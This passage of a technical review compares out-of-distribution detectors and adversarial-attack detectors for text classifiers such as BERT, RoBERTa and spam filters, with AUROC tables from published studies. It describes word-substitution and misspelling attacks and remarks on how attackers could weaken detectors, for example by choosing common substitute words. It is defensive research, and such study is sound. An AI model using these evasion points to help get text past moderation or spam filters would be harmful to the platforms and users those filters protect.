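With newsgroup posts as normal text, the Llama-2 ratios had an AUROC of 1.000 on SST-2, RTE and IMDB. Plain likelihood from the 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.008, 0.063 and 0.755. Zhang and colleagues attribute the very low scores to the length of newsgroup posts, the same problem that Arora and colleagues had with IMDB reviews. Plain likelihood is therefore a weak baseline, and perplexity would have been fairer. The paper's notation also suggests that the plain likelihood came from the untuned model. If so, the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of using a ratio.

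Length may also help the ratio, because a long post has more tokens to provide evidence. Length is probably not the whole explanation, since the ratio also separated the posts from IMDB reviews. But these pairs are easy to separate, and Uppaal and colleagues had already separated such texts almost perfectly with the much smaller RoBERTa.

User requests are a harder test, because the normal and OOD texts are alike in length and style. The table gives AUROC for the smaller Llama-2 model, the contrastive method, and the Mahalanobis detector of Podolskiy and colleagues. Only the Mahalanobis detector uses intent labels.

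| Dataset | Likelihood | Ratio | Contrastive | Mahalanobis, with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD | 0.960 | 0.994 | 0.990 | 0.998 |
| SNIPS | 0.912 | 0.993 | 0.963 | 0.978 |
| CLINC150 | 0.821 | 0.917 | 0.902 | 0.982 |

Among methods that don't use labels, the ratio performs best on all three datasets. On CLINC150, labels matter more than model size, perhaps because the 150 intents provide a lot of information about what is normal. The 13-billion-parameter model did no better there, scoring 0.915.

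### Spam with deliberate misspellings

Zhang and colleagues also ran tests on four spam collections, which are closer to adversarial text because some spammers misspell words to get past filters. The middle columns of the table show results without training on spam. For the last column, the team tuned the second model on spam.

| Collection | Likelihood | Ratio | Ratio, second model tuned on spam |
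|---|---|---|---|
| LingSpam | 0.552 | 0.967 | 0.998 |
| Enron | 0.721 | 0.991 | 0.999 |
| SpamAssassin | 0.964 | 0.960 | 0.998 |
| SMS | 0.960 | 0.866 | 1.000 |

The ratio did much better than likelihood on two collections but clearly worse on text messages. Zhang and colleagues attribute the worse result to deliberate misspellings, which are not part of the ordinary language that the general model represents. They did not test this explanation, for example by correcting the spelling, but it fits the formula. If a misspelling makes a message a hundred times less probable under both models, the ratio does not change.

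The same could happen with an awkward synonym in a movie review. The ratio would rise only if the synonym lowered the review's probability more under the tuned model than under the general one. Gangal and colleagues' second model might work better here, because it was trained on text with random substitutions and should give a swapped word relatively more probability. Neither paper tested word-substitution attacks.

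Tuning the second model on spam solved the problem, but it requires examples of what the detector should catch. With those examples, an ordinary RoBERTa classifier scored at least 0.997 on all four collections.

The ratio can also fail badly on short inputs. For a Llama-2 model tuned to solve maths problems, the ratio computed on the question alone had an AUROC of 0.054 when the OOD texts were yes-or-no questions on general topics. Zhang and colleagues had the model answer each question first and then scored the answer given the question, which raised the AUROC to 0.716. But for a legal chatbot, that score did worse than chance, and scoring the answer alone worked best.

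### Distances inside large models

Older detectors can also use the embeddings and logits of large models. In *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023) tested four such detectors on LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. They computed Mahalanobis and cosine distances from the last token's embedding. Cosine distance compares the directions of embeddings. They computed the other two scores, maximum softmax probability and energy, from the model's logits for the first token of each class name, such as "positive".

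Without tuning, both distances had an AUROC of at least 0.990 when the OOD text came from a different task. The confidence scores were unreliable. On newsgroup posts, the top probability scored between 0.441 and 0.622, because an untuned model often doesn't produce the class names.

For a harder test, Liu and colleagues treated half of CLINC150's banking intents as normal and the other half as OOD, then did the same for travel. The table gives AUROC for cosine distance and one RoBERTa result for comparison.

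| Model | Banking | Travel |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B, untuned | 0.891 | 0.887 |
| LLaMA 65B, untuned | 0.956 | 0.976 |
| LLaMA 7B, tuned | 0.964 | 0.978 |
| RoBERTa large, tuned | 0.793 | – |

Liu and colleagues tuned the small model to write out the class name, and found that this preserved OOD detection better than adding a classification layer. The tuning worked about as well as using a model nine times larger.

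The paper calls cosine distance the best detector, but it clearly beat Mahalanobis distance only when there were few examples. With plenty of data, the two were about equal. With one newsgroup post per class, cosine distance scored 0.991 and Mahalanobis distance scored 0.5, because a class's variation can't be estimated from one example.

Liu and colleagues attribute the success of cosine distance with LLaMA to how much its embeddings vary in direction. In RoBERTa, the embeddings of two CLINC150 requests had an average cosine similarity of 0.999, so nearly all of them pointed the same way. In LLaMA the average was 0.473, so their directions differed more.

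LLaMA still made errors on requests very similar to the normal text. When the normal text was questions about bank balances, it accepted "what is the balance on my bills", which belongs to another intent. Podolskiy and colleagues saw the same kind of error with RoBERTa. Like them, Liu and colleagues did not test adversarial text.

### Newer tests and direct prompting

The Llama and Mistral models in these two studies date from 2023. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) still describes both studies in its account of OOD detection, along with work that uses the LoRA weights themselves. *Text-ADBench* (Xiao and Fan, 2025) is a broader benchmark for detectors that use embeddings. It includes text from news, social media and scientific publications, and tests embeddings from models ranging from GloVe and BERT to LLaMA-3, Mistral and OpenAI's embedding models.

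A developer can also ask a chat model directly whether an input is out of scope. *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* (2025) gave three models, including LLaMA-3 70B, a prompt that listed the possible intents and defined an "out of scope" label but included no training examples. The model returns a label instead of a score, so there is no threshold to adjust.

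The prompt also states what counts as normal. According to *Safeguarding Large Language Models* (2024), OOD is very hard to define for a large model because its training data is so vast, but it can be defined for a specific task, for example as text irrelevant to that task. By this definition, a movie review with two swapped words is still in scope for a movie-review classifier, and a model that follows the prompt correctly should accept it.

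## Which out-of-distribution methods have been tested on adversarial text?

Only three of the twelve methods in the table below are known to have been tested on adversarial text: maximum softmax probability, Mahalanobis distance and perplexity. Yoo and colleagues tested Mahalanobis distance and perplexity in March 2022, and Chiang and Lee tested Mahalanobis distance and maximum softmax probability a month later.

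Chiang and Lee used attacked texts that Yoo and colleagues had generated, so the two papers are not independent evidence. All three methods faced the same four word-substitution attacks. If a detector reacts to some quirk of those texts, such as clumsy English, the results in both papers will make it look better than it is.

In the table, "none found" leaves open the possibility of a test in an appendix or a little-known paper.

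| Method and paper | Designed to flag | OOD data in that paper | Adversarial text in that paper | Adversarial text in later papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability (Hendrycks and Gimpel) | Unfamiliar inputs and likely errors | Other reviews, held-out topics, tweets, blogs | No | Attacks: Chiang and Lee. Challenge data: Arora and colleagues |
| Energy (Liu, Owens and colleagues) | Unfamiliar inputs | Images only | None found | None found |
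| Outlier exposure (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich) | Unfamiliar inputs | Ten other text collections per classifier | None found | None found |
| Synthetic outliers (Abbas and colleagues) | New domains, and new classes within a domain | Maths, code, reviews, other kinds of harmful text | None found | None found |
| Mahalanobis distance (Lee and colleagues) | OOD and attacked images | Other image datasets | Attacked images, no text | Attacks: Yoo and colleagues; Chiang and Lee |
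| Contrastive training (Zhou and colleagues) | Text from other tasks, new classes | Other datasets, held-out classes | None found | None found |
| Nearest neighbours (Uppaal and colleagues) | Text from other sources, new classes | Other datasets, held-out news categories | None found | None found |
| TRUSTED | Text from other datasets | Pairs drawn from eight datasets | None found | None found |
| GNOME | Semantic and background shift | Text with either shift | None found | None found |
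| AP-OOD (Hofmann and colleagues) | Inputs unlike a language model's training text | Other news, forum posts, chats, other translation texts | None found | None found |
| Perplexity (Arora and colleagues) | Mainly background shift | Other reviews and genres, held-out classes | Challenge data only | Attacks: Yoo and colleagues |
| Likelihood ratio (Gangal and colleagues) | Requests an assistant can't handle | Held-out intents, collected OOD requests | None found | Misspelled spam: Zhang and colleagues |

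Nearly all the OOD data in the table consists of whole texts or images from another source or class, but the definitions behind the methods can be broader. Hofmann and colleagues count an input as OOD if its probability under the normal distribution falls below a threshold, which could include a strangely reworded news article. But when they tested AP-OOD beyond summaries and translations, they used recordings of machines, training a classifier on the sounds of seven machines and using eight other machines as OOD data. AP-OOD missed 22.4% of the OOD recordings, compared with 36.4% for the maximum softmax probability. Hofmann and colleagues acknowledge that many plausible OOD inputs remain untested.

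Arora and colleagues' challenge sets and Zhang and colleagues' misspelled spam come closer to adversarial text. Abbas and colleagues used ToxiGen, a dataset for "adversarial and implicit hate speech detection" according to its full title, but they treated its statements as text from a similar source with different classes, not as an attack on their own detector.

Like OutFlip, a 2021 method described in a survey by Lang and colleagues uses attack techniques to create training data. It starts with a few OOD examples and generates more by making small worst-case changes to their internal representations. The survey compares OOD detection with six related fields, including domain adaptation and transfer learning, but not with attack detection, and it doesn't include attacks among its topics for future research.

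### Detectors built for attacks

Researchers who wanted to stop attacks built their own systems. Most of these systems try to recover the correct label as well as detect the attack.

**Pruthi and colleagues' word recogniser** targets misspellings. It builds on semi-character networks, which represent a word by its first letter, its last letter and the unordered letters in between, so "beuatiful" and "beautiful" have the same representation. The recogniser is trained on words with random additions, deletions, swaps and keyboard slips, so it needs no attack examples.

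Pruthi and colleagues added fallback rules for rare and unseen words, which cut the recogniser's error by 3.3 percentage points, or about a third. They found that the most accurate recogniser is not always the best defence, because robustness also depends on what they call sensitivity, roughly the number of different outputs an attacker can produce by misspelling the same text. A developer could also use the recogniser as a detector by flagging any text in which it changes a word.

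**DISP**, from *Learning to Discriminate Perturbations for Blocking Adversarial Attacks in Text Classification* (2019), targets misspellings and word swaps. One model marks tokens that seem altered, and another estimates each original token's embedding from context. DISP then replaces each marked token with a word whose embedding is close to the estimate. It can be used with any classifier.

The model that marks tokens needs altered text for training, which the developer makes from ordinary training text. Altered words are hard to detect in a review like "A gradual start, but the last hour is splendid", where "gradual" and "splendid" replaced "slow" and "superb", because the replacements are ordinary words, spelled correctly.

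**ADFAR**, from *Defending Pre-trained Language Models from Adversarial Word Substitutions Without Performance Sacrifice* (2021), defends against word substitution and needs attacked texts for training. An anomaly detector, trained together with the classifier, flags whole texts that look attacked. ADFAR then randomly replaces some words in the flagged texts, favouring rare ones, with synonyms, which may undo the attacker's substitutions before the text is classified.

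The next table shows BERT's accuracy in percent on two collections of movie reviews, MR and SST-2, as ADFAR's parts are added one at a time. The attack is TextFooler.

| Defence | MR, normal | MR, attacked | SST-2, normal | SST-2, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2 | 16.9 | 93.1 | 39.8 |
| Training on attacked texts | 85.6 | 34.6 | 92.6 | 48.8 |
| Plus random replacement | 85.0 | 72.8 | 90.6 | 82.6 |
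| Plus anomaly detection | 86.6 | 66.0 | 92.3 | 73.8 |

Random replacement provides most of the protection but slightly lowers accuracy on normal text. The anomaly detector avoids this loss by leaving texts that look normal unchanged. But it also lowers accuracy on attacked text by 6.8 points on MR and 8.8 on SST-2, probably because replacement isn't applied to the attacks it misses.

**DARCY**, by Le and colleagues, defends against fixed triggers with a honeypot, or trap. The developer trains the classifier to react very strongly to certain planted words. An attacker searching for a short string that forces a prediction will tend to find those words because they work so well. A second network flags texts that set off the planted reaction. DARCY needs no examples of real attacks, since the developer makes the traps.

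Le and colleagues compared DARCY with a baseline labelled "OOD" and with ScRNN, a semi-character network. The table gives AUROC on one dataset for three kinds of classifier.

| Detector | Recurrent network | Convolutional network | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| OOD baseline | 0.525 | 0.748 | 0.356 |
| ScRNN | 0.519 | 0.573 | 0.518 |
| DARCY with five traps | 0.923 | 0.912 | 0.923 |

ScRNN did little better than guessing, which makes sense because it looks for misspellings and a trigger need not contain one. The OOD baseline did worse than guessing on BERT, where it flagged 48.2% of attacked texts and 63.9% of normal ones. This result covers only one baseline and one type of attack, so it is weak evidence of how other OOD scores would do.

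DARCY's results depend on the number of traps. With one trap, its AUROC on the recurrent network was 0.748. Even with five, its false positive rate ranged from 0.1% to 14.7% across twelve combinations of data and classifier.

### Do researchers still test the two separately?

Chiang and Lee wrote in 2022 that OOD papers did not discuss how their methods behave on adversarial text, and that attack-detection papers did not test their methods on OOD text. They cite three papers for the first claim and two for the second. One of the three, by Hendrycks and colleagues, discusses adversarial examples only to explain why it leaves them out.

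Researchers had already applied OOD methods to adversarial text, as DARCY's OOD baseline shows. Yoo and colleagues did the same because attacks vary widely and real examples are scarce, which makes a detector that learns only from normal text attractive. They took the Gaussian score that Lee and colleagues had developed for images and removed its final training step, which needs attack examples. Their tests included only normal and attacked text, so they don't show how the same detectors would treat OOD text.

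It matters to test detectors on both OOD and adversarial text because results on OOD text don't show how a detector will treat adversarial text. A detector for movie reviews might flag anything that differs from normal reviews, including both a tax question and a review with swapped words. Or it might flag only OOD text, such as the tax question, and accept the altered review as normal.

Chiang and Lee studied normal, OOD and adversarial text together. For each of three training datasets, they combined three OOD datasets with four attacks. They sampled 500 texts of each kind, except where an attack produced too few successful examples.

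Their description of OOD papers still fits recent work. The main experiments of Abbas and colleagues (2025) and Hofmann and colleagues (2026) use no attacked text, although two papers cannot represent the whole field. It is less clear whether anyone has since tested an attack detector on OOD text.

### Why the two lines of research stayed apart

Li, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models*, bring together research on adversarial attacks, text from new domains and classifiers' shortcuts. They treat all three as studies of distribution shift and ask why researchers pursued them separately.

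Part of the explanation is historical. Researchers first studied attacks that make tiny changes to continuous data such as images, and they measured a model's worst-case performance, whereas those who study new domains measure how it performs on text from a different source.

Researchers can study a new domain by measuring accuracy on an existing dataset, but to study an attack they usually need a particular model to run it against, and they then report how often the attack succeeds and how many queries it makes. Li and colleagues consider ordinary accuracy meaningless for attacked texts, because the attack keeps only those that the model gets wrong. They also blame the lack of a common benchmark on "idiomatic lock-in", meaning that each line of research has its own established terms and habits.

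Their survey is mostly about how well models perform under shift, but the same obstacles apply to testing detectors. Yelp reviews can serve as OOD data for any movie-review classifier, but attacks have to be run again for each classifier because a text that fools one may not fool another. Yoo and colleagues report that generating 5,000 attacked IMDB reviews with TF-adj took up to 44 hours. At that speed, it would be impractical to attack every trained model in a comparison as large as TRUSTED's, which has roughly 51,000 configurations. Yoo and colleagues reduced the problem by publishing attacked texts for four types of classifier, including BERT and RoBERTa.

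Li and colleagues suggest generating attacks against one base model and using the same texts to test others, which would make results easier to compare. But some of the texts would not fool the other models.

Hendrycks and colleagues left out adversarial attacks because they doubted that the attacks were realistic. Li and colleagues partly agree, since automated attacks can produce text that people would rarely write. However, they consider attacks important when errors could be disastrous, when a system will face unforeseeable inputs, or when people have a motive to look for rare weaknesses, for example to spread fake news. Spam filters and moderation tools face such people every day, so doubts about realism are a poor reason to leave attacks out of their tests.

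In 2023, Li and colleagues also recommended trying OOD detectors on attacks. They reasoned that methods such as perplexity, which detect background shift well, may also detect attacks that change a text's style. Yoo and colleagues had already tested perplexity on word-substitution attacks by then.

The argument also covers only "black-box" attacks, which need no information about the model's internals or probabilities and usually paraphrase the text. TextFooler instead uses the classifier's probabilities to choose individual words to swap, so perplexity's success at detecting changes of style is weak evidence that it would catch TextFooler.

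## How well do out-of-distribution scores catch altered words and characters?

In tests by Yoo and colleagues, GPT-2's perplexity gave a movie review altered by TextFooler a higher score than a normal review about 77% of the time, while a distance-based OOD score did so nearly 95% of the time. The tests also included two detectors built to catch attacks. The distance-based score did much worse on short reviews, and it nearly failed on one classifier trained on longer ones.

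### Four attacks on four datasets

Yoo and colleagues attacked classifiers trained on IMDB and SST-2 movie reviews, Yelp restaurant reviews, and AG-News, a set of news items in four categories. The median text length is 161 words in IMDB, 152 in Yelp, 44 in AG-News and 16 in SST-2.

The four attacks differ in where their replacement words come from and in how similar the altered text must be to the original. The success rates in the table are for attacks on BERT.

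| Attack | Source of replacement words | Minimum similarity | Success on IMDB | Success on SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Word vectors adjusted to place synonyms close together | 0.84 | 99% | 96% |
| PWWS | WordNet, a database of synonyms | none | 97% | 87% |
| BAE | BERT's own guesses for a hidden word | 0.94 | 64% | 61% |
| TF-adj | Same as TextFooler | 0.98 | 11% | 5% |

On SST-2, TF-adj produced only about 80 altered texts, too few for a test. The main results therefore cover 30 combinations of dataset, attack and model (BERT or RoBERTa) instead of 32. Each test set is about half normal texts and half successful attacks, and the two halves come from different original texts. Besides AUROC, Yoo and colleagues report the share of attacks caught when the threshold flags 10% of normal texts.

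Their baseline, which they call "MLE" (maximum likelihood estimation), is the simplified version of Lee and colleagues' Gaussian score. Here, MLE means using the ordinary mean and covariance of the training embeddings. Unlike the usual Mahalanobis detector, the baseline gives each class its own covariance matrix and uses the class that the classifier predicted, even if another class mean is nearer. It is still close enough to that detector to count as a direct test of an OOD method on adversarial text.

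### Robust density estimation

Yoo and colleagues' own detector, robust density estimation (RDE), is meant to fix two weaknesses in that baseline.

The Mahalanobis distance divides by the variance of normal texts in the embedding's 768 dimensions, and some of these variances are as small as 10⁻¹². Tiny errors in estimating the mean can therefore change the score enormously. A few odd training texts can also shift the estimated mean and inflate the covariance.

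RDE works in four steps:

1. Take the final embeddings of 8,000 training texts.
2. Reduce each embedding to 100 numbers with kernel principal component analysis (kernel PCA). Ordinary PCA keeps the directions in which the data vary most. The kernel version first measures the similarity between each pair of embeddings a and b as exp(−γ‖a − b‖²), which is 1 for identical embeddings and close to 0 for distant ones. This allows it to follow curved patterns.
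3. For each class, find the subset of texts whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant, which measures how much space the texts fill. The default subset is slightly more than half of the texts. Use its mean and covariance for the whole class.
4. Classify a new text, reduce its embedding in the same way, and compute its likelihood under the predicted class's Gaussian. Flag the text if the likelihood is low.

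A one-dimensional example, where the determinant is the variance, illustrates the third step. Suppose the training values are −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 and 30. Their mean is 5 and their standard deviation is 11.3, so a new value of 8 is only 0.27 standard deviations from the mean and looks normal. The five values with the smallest variance are −2 to 2, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.41. The new value is 5.7 of these standard deviations from this mean.

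RDE needs no attacked texts, and fitting it takes about 25 seconds.

Most of the method's gain over the baseline comes from kernel PCA. When TextFooler attacked BERT on IMDB, the baseline caught 86.3% of the attacks at a 10% false-alarm rate. Reducing the embeddings with ordinary PCA raised this to 89.5%, and using kernel PCA instead raised it to 96.3%. Adding the outlier-resistant covariance estimate brought it to 96.6%.

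Dropping most of the dimensions helps, even though PCA first discards the directions where normal requests hardly vary, which is where Podolskiy and colleagues had found that OOD requests stand out. The attacks must therefore also be detectable in the directions where normal reviews vary a lot. This makes sense because an attack has to move a text from one class towards another, and the difference between classes accounts for much of the normal variation.

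### Looking for rare words

Frequency-guided word substitution (FGWS) uses word counts instead of embeddings. Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*, found that word-substitution attacks tend to replace common words with rarer ones. When PWWS attacked a RoBERTa classifier on IMDB, a typical substitute was about 12 times rarer in the training data than the word it replaced.

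The search for a wrong label doesn't seem to cause this gap in word frequency. The gap was even larger, at about 67 times, when Mozes and colleagues swapped random words for random synonyms. People mostly write common words, so a word's listed synonyms will usually be rarer.

FGWS finds every word in a text X whose frequency is below a threshold. It looks up synonyms in WordNet and similar words in the GloVe word vectors, and substitutes the most frequent candidate if it is more common than the original word. This gives a new text X′. If y is the label the classifier gave to X, FGWS flags the text when

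p(y | X) − p(y | X′) > γ.

In one example, PWWS changed "smart" to "impertinent" and "sweet" to "odoriferous" in a positive review of a romantic comedy, and RoBERTa labelled it negative with a probability of 56.3%. FGWS changed both words back, and the probability of "negative" fell to 0.1%, a large enough drop for FGWS to flag the text.

How well FGWS works depends on how the developer tunes it. Against PWWS attacks on a RoBERTa classifier using IMDB data, Mozes and colleagues caught 76.4% of altered texts with a 9.3% false-alarm rate, while Yoo and colleagues caught 92.1% with a 10% rate. Tuning may explain part of the difference, because Mozes and colleagues set the frequency threshold using a simpler attack, and Yoo and colleagues set it using examples of the attack they were testing. *RedHerring Attack* (2025) re-ran FGWS on four datasets with equal numbers of altered and original texts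 and found accuracy in a similar range, from 80% to 90%.

An attacker could also choose common substitutes. Mozes and colleagues limited attacks to substitutes as frequent as the words they replaced. The attacks then succeeded much less often because they had fewer words to choose from. It is still unclear whether FGWS can catch the ones that do succeed.

### Results on word substitution

The table gives AUROC for Yoo and colleagues' attacks on BERT.

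| Dataset | Attack | Perplexity | FGWS | MLE | RDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | TextFooler | 0.769 | 0.871 | 0.945 | 0.977 |
| IMDB | PWWS | 0.717 | 0.908 | 0.924 | 0.952 |
| IMDB | BAE | 0.673 | 0.709 | 0.937 | 0.969 |
| IMDB | TF-adj | 0.679 | 0.784 | 0.953 | 0.987 |
| AG-News | TextFooler | 0.910 | 0.842 | 0.935 | 0.969 |
| AG-News | PWWS | 0.895 | 0.908 | 0.920 | 0.954 |
| AG-News | BAE | 0.730 | 0.713 | 0.928 | 0.969 |
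| AG-News | TF-adj | 0.733 | 0.719 | 0.920 | 0.975 |
| SST-2 | TextFooler | 0.731 | 0.736 | 0.798 | 0.877 |
| SST-2 | PWWS | 0.734 | 0.867 | 0.784 | 0.866 |
| SST-2 | BAE | 0.670 | 0.603 | 0.768 | 0.810 |
| Yelp | TextFooler | 0.766 | 0.870 | 0.665 | 0.964 |
| Yelp | PWWS | 0.742 | 0.910 | 0.669 | 0.949 |
| Yelp | BAE | 0.652 | 0.703 | 0.675 | 0.962 |
| Yelp | TF-adj | 0.631 | 0.823 | 0.667 | 0.964 |

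RDE had the highest AUROC in 29 of the 30 combinations. The exception was PWWS on SST-2 with BERT, where FGWS was 0.001 ahead. The gap was much larger at a 10% false alarm rate, where FGWS caught 79.9% of those attacks and RDE caught 54.3%. PWWS has no similarity requirement, so its substitutions can include the rare words that FGWS detects.

Perplexity performed above chance in every test, but Yoo and colleagues consider it inadequate as a detector. It did best on news items altered by TextFooler or PWWS, and much worse on BAE and TF-adj. BAE chooses replacements that a language model predicts for that position, so GPT-2 should also assign them high probability. FGWS also performed poorly on BAE and TF-adj, while the embedding scores were much less affected.

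The baseline, an ordinary Gaussian score, can work well with one classifier and fail with another. On Yelp, its AUROC against TextFooler was 0.963 with RoBERTa but 0.665 with BERT, so testing only RoBERTa would not have revealed the problem. RDE scored 0.964 with BERT and 0.970 with RoBERTa. The near-zero variances may have caused the baseline's failure, since RDE removes them and does not fail in this way.

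RDE's best AUROC on IMDB came against TF-adj, the attack with the strictest similarity requirement. TF-adj succeeded on only 11% of reviews. These were probably already close to the boundary between classes, so some may have looked unusual before the attack changed any words. The result therefore doesn't necessarily mean that small changes are easy to detect.

A second version of the test includes the altered texts' originals among the normal texts, which helps to check this for TextFooler. TextFooler succeeded on 99% of the IMDB reviews it attacked, so nearly every normal review that BERT labelled correctly was the original of an altered one. RDE's AUROC was again 0.977, so the score does respond to the alteration. The check does not settle the question for TF-adj, because there were about nine normal reviews for each altered one and most of those normal reviews were not originals of successful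 attacks.

### Are short texts harder?

All the methods except perplexity did clearly worse on SST-2 than on IMDB when TextFooler attacked BERT. At a 10% false alarm rate, the Gaussian baseline caught 33.3% of the attacks on SST-2 and 86.3% on IMDB, while RDE caught 66.1% on SST-2 and 96.6% on IMDB. Perplexity caught 31.7% on SST-2, so the Gaussian baseline's clear advantage over perplexity in AUROC on that dataset almost disappears at a threshold a developer might use.

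Yoo and colleagues suggest that SST-2 is harder because its texts are shorter. Comparison with IMDB supports this, since both datasets contain movie reviews with the same two labels and BERT is about equally accurate on them. An attack on a short review may also need to change very little to succeed. In one SST-2 review, replacing "implausible" with "improbable" was enough to change the predicted label.

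The other datasets give weaker evidence that length matters. AG-News texts are about a quarter as long as IMDB reviews, yet RDE did almost as well on them. Length may matter only below some point, or something else about SST-2 may make detection hard. Cutting IMDB reviews to 16 words and attacking them would be a better test.

These results also suggest that averaging over many tokens doesn't make attacks on long texts harder to detect, probably because an attack on a long review usually has to change more words.

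### Nine attacks and halfspace-mass depth

*Toward Stronger Textual Attack Detectors* (Colombo, Picot and colleagues, 2023) extended the benchmark into STAKEOUT, which keeps the four attacks, adds five more, and covers IMDB, AG-News and SST-2 with BERT and RoBERTa. Three of the new attacks, TextBugger, DeepWordBug and the misspelling attack by Pruthi and colleagues, change characters. The other two, IGA and an attack by Kuleshov and colleagues, substitute words, though IGA failed on IMDB.

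Their detector, LAROUSSE, measures how central a text's final embedding is among the training texts with the same predicted label. Like TRUSTED, an OOD detector that Colombo also worked on, it uses a data depth, but a different one called halfspace-mass depth. The developer prepares it by repeating these steps 10,000 times:

1. Pick 32 training embeddings at random.
2. Draw a random direction and project the 32 embeddings onto it, so that each has a position on a line.
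3. Cut the line at a random point in the middle half of the range the embeddings cover.
4. Record the share of the 32 on each side of the cut.

To score a new text, LAROUSSE projects it onto each of the 10,000 directions, finds which side of each cut it falls on, and averages the recorded shares for those sides. A low average means the text is unusual.

Suppose the training texts are spread evenly from 0 to 10 along a line, so the cuts fall between 2.5 and 7.5. A text at 5 is always on the side with more training texts, and the share of training texts on its side averages 0.625. A text at 20 or 200 is always above the cut, along with 25% to 75% of the training texts, so the share averages 0.5 for both. In this one-dimensional case, the depth stops falling once a text is outside the range of the cuts, whereas the Mahalanobis distance keeps growing.

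This depth, like TRUSTED's, needs no covariance matrix. The table shows averages over all the datasets and attacks. "False alarms" is the share of normal texts flagged when the threshold catches 90% of attacks.

| Score | Computed from | AUROC, BERT | False alarms, BERT | AUROC, RoBERTa | False alarms, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | GPT-2 | 0.761 | 58.4% | 0.777 | 56.0% |
| Mahalanobis | Final embedding | 0.888 | 49.7% | 0.899 | 44.1% |
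| Mahalanobis | Logits | 0.901 | 32.3% | 0.900 | 31.9% |
| LAROUSSE | Final embedding | 0.920 | 32.1% | 0.934 | 29.0% |
| Halfspace-mass depth | Logits | 0.919 | 35.8% | 0.928 | 32.1% |

LAROUSSE has the best averages, but its advantage depends on which Mahalanobis score it is compared with. When both use BERT's final embeddings, LAROUSSE has a false alarm rate of 32.1%, compared with 49.7% for Mahalanobis. Using the logits instead lowers the Mahalanobis rate to 32.3%, almost the same as LAROUSSE. On AG-News, Mahalanobis on the logits has the best AUROC, 0.948, compared with 0.928 for LAROUSSE.

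Colombo and colleagues attribute their Mahalanobis baseline to Yoo and colleagues, but the formula they give uses the ordinary mean and covariance, as the MLE baseline does, without the refinements that make up RDE. The results also suggest that their baseline is closer to MLE than to RDE. The next table compares Yoo and colleagues' AUROC for BERT, averaged over IMDB, AG-News and SST-2, with the STAKEOUT averages for the same attacks.

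| Attack | MLE, Yoo and colleagues | Mahalanobis, Colombo and colleagues | RDE, Yoo and colleagues | LAROUSSE, Colombo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 0.893 | 0.898 | 0.941 | 0.933 |
| PWWS | 0.876 | 0.880 | 0.924 | 0.913 |
| BAE | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.916 | 0.913 |

The Mahalanobis column nearly matches MLE and is well below RDE. LAROUSSE therefore improves on a plain Gaussian score, but there is no sign that it improves on RDE. RDE's small lead over LAROUSSE may come from differences in the altered texts and random samples the papers used.

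Both papers also leave out the classifier's top probability as a baseline. Altered texts that end up just past the boundary between classes should also have a low top probability, so it is unclear how much the distance and depth scores add to it. An attacker can weaken the embedding scores by pushing a text further past the boundary.

The results also vary with the choice of normal texts. For the Kuleshov and Pruthi attacks on IMDB, LAROUSSE's false alarm rate changed by more than 30 percentage points between random samples, so a difference of a few points between detectors on one attack is weak evidence that one is better.

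### Which attacks are hardest to detect?

The next table shows Colombo and colleagues' BERT results for each attack. LAROUSSE uses the final embedding, and false alarms are again counted at the threshold that catches 90% of attacks.

| Attack | What it changes | AUROC, GPT-2 | AUROC, LAROUSSE | False alarms, GPT-2 | False alarms, LAROUSSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruthi | characters | 0.677 | 0.858 | 74.2% | 68.9% |
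| IGA | words | 0.808 | 0.901 | 53.5% | 60.9% |
| BAE | words | 0.684 | 0.913 | 73.0% | 22.9% |
| PWWS | words | 0.779 | 0.913 | 53.7% | 28.6% |
| DeepWordBug | characters | 0.855 | 0.916 | 38.8% | 48.8% |
| Kuleshov | words | 0.742 | 0.919 | 65.1% | 47.0% |
| TextFooler | words | 0.802 | 0.933 | 48.6% | 18.3% |
| TextBugger | characters | 0.828 | 0.946 | 46.7% | 32.7% |
| TF-adj | words | 0.692 | 0.969 | 70.3% | 7.9% |

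The Pruthi attack was the hardest for LAROUSSE to detect. It imitates common typing errors and limits the number of words it changes, so it leaves most of the text unchanged. IGA was the next hardest, but this may be partly because it has no results on IMDB, the easiest dataset for LAROUSSE.

Colombo and colleagues report averages for BERT that suggest attacks on words are easier to detect than attacks on characters, although they conclude the opposite. LAROUSSE has a mean AUROC of 0.925 on the six word-level attacks and 0.907 on the three character-level ones, with mean false alarm rates of 31% and 50%. Leaving out TF-adj, which is unusually easy to detect, narrows the gap but doesn't reverse it. Detection also varies more within each group than between the group averages, since the character-level group contains both the hardest attack to detect and one of the easiest.

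Yoo and colleagues also tested the Pruthi attack, which misspells words, with similar results. On IMDB with BERT, RDE's AUROC was 0.910, compared with 0.952 to 0.987 on word substitutions. The Gaussian baseline scored 0.902 and perplexity scored 0.550. FGWS is not designed for misspellings, because a misspelled word has no synonyms to look up.

Some detectors built to catch attacks also do better on altered words than on altered characters. *Exploring Gradient-Guided Masked Language Model to Detect Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compares three of them on AG-News with BERT. WDR deletes each word in turn and learns from how the classifier's output changes. GradMask hides the words that most affect the prediction, and MLMD uses a masked language model. Their accuracy ranged from 96.2% to 98.3% on TextFooler, which replaces words, and from 89.4% to 93.8% on DeepWordBug, which alters characters.

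If the system has a good spelling corrector, low scores on character-level attacks are less worrying than equally low scores on word substitutions would be.

GPT-2 has a lower AUROC than LAROUSSE on every attack, but on IGA and DeepWordBug it raises fewer false alarms when the threshold catches 90% of the attacks. This suggests that the two scores miss different texts, and Colombo and colleagues propose combining them. They also found that the last few layers separate altered from normal text better than the early layers do, and that the best layer depends on the dataset. A detector might therefore work better if it used several layers, as some OOD detectors do.

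### A detector that looks for replaced words

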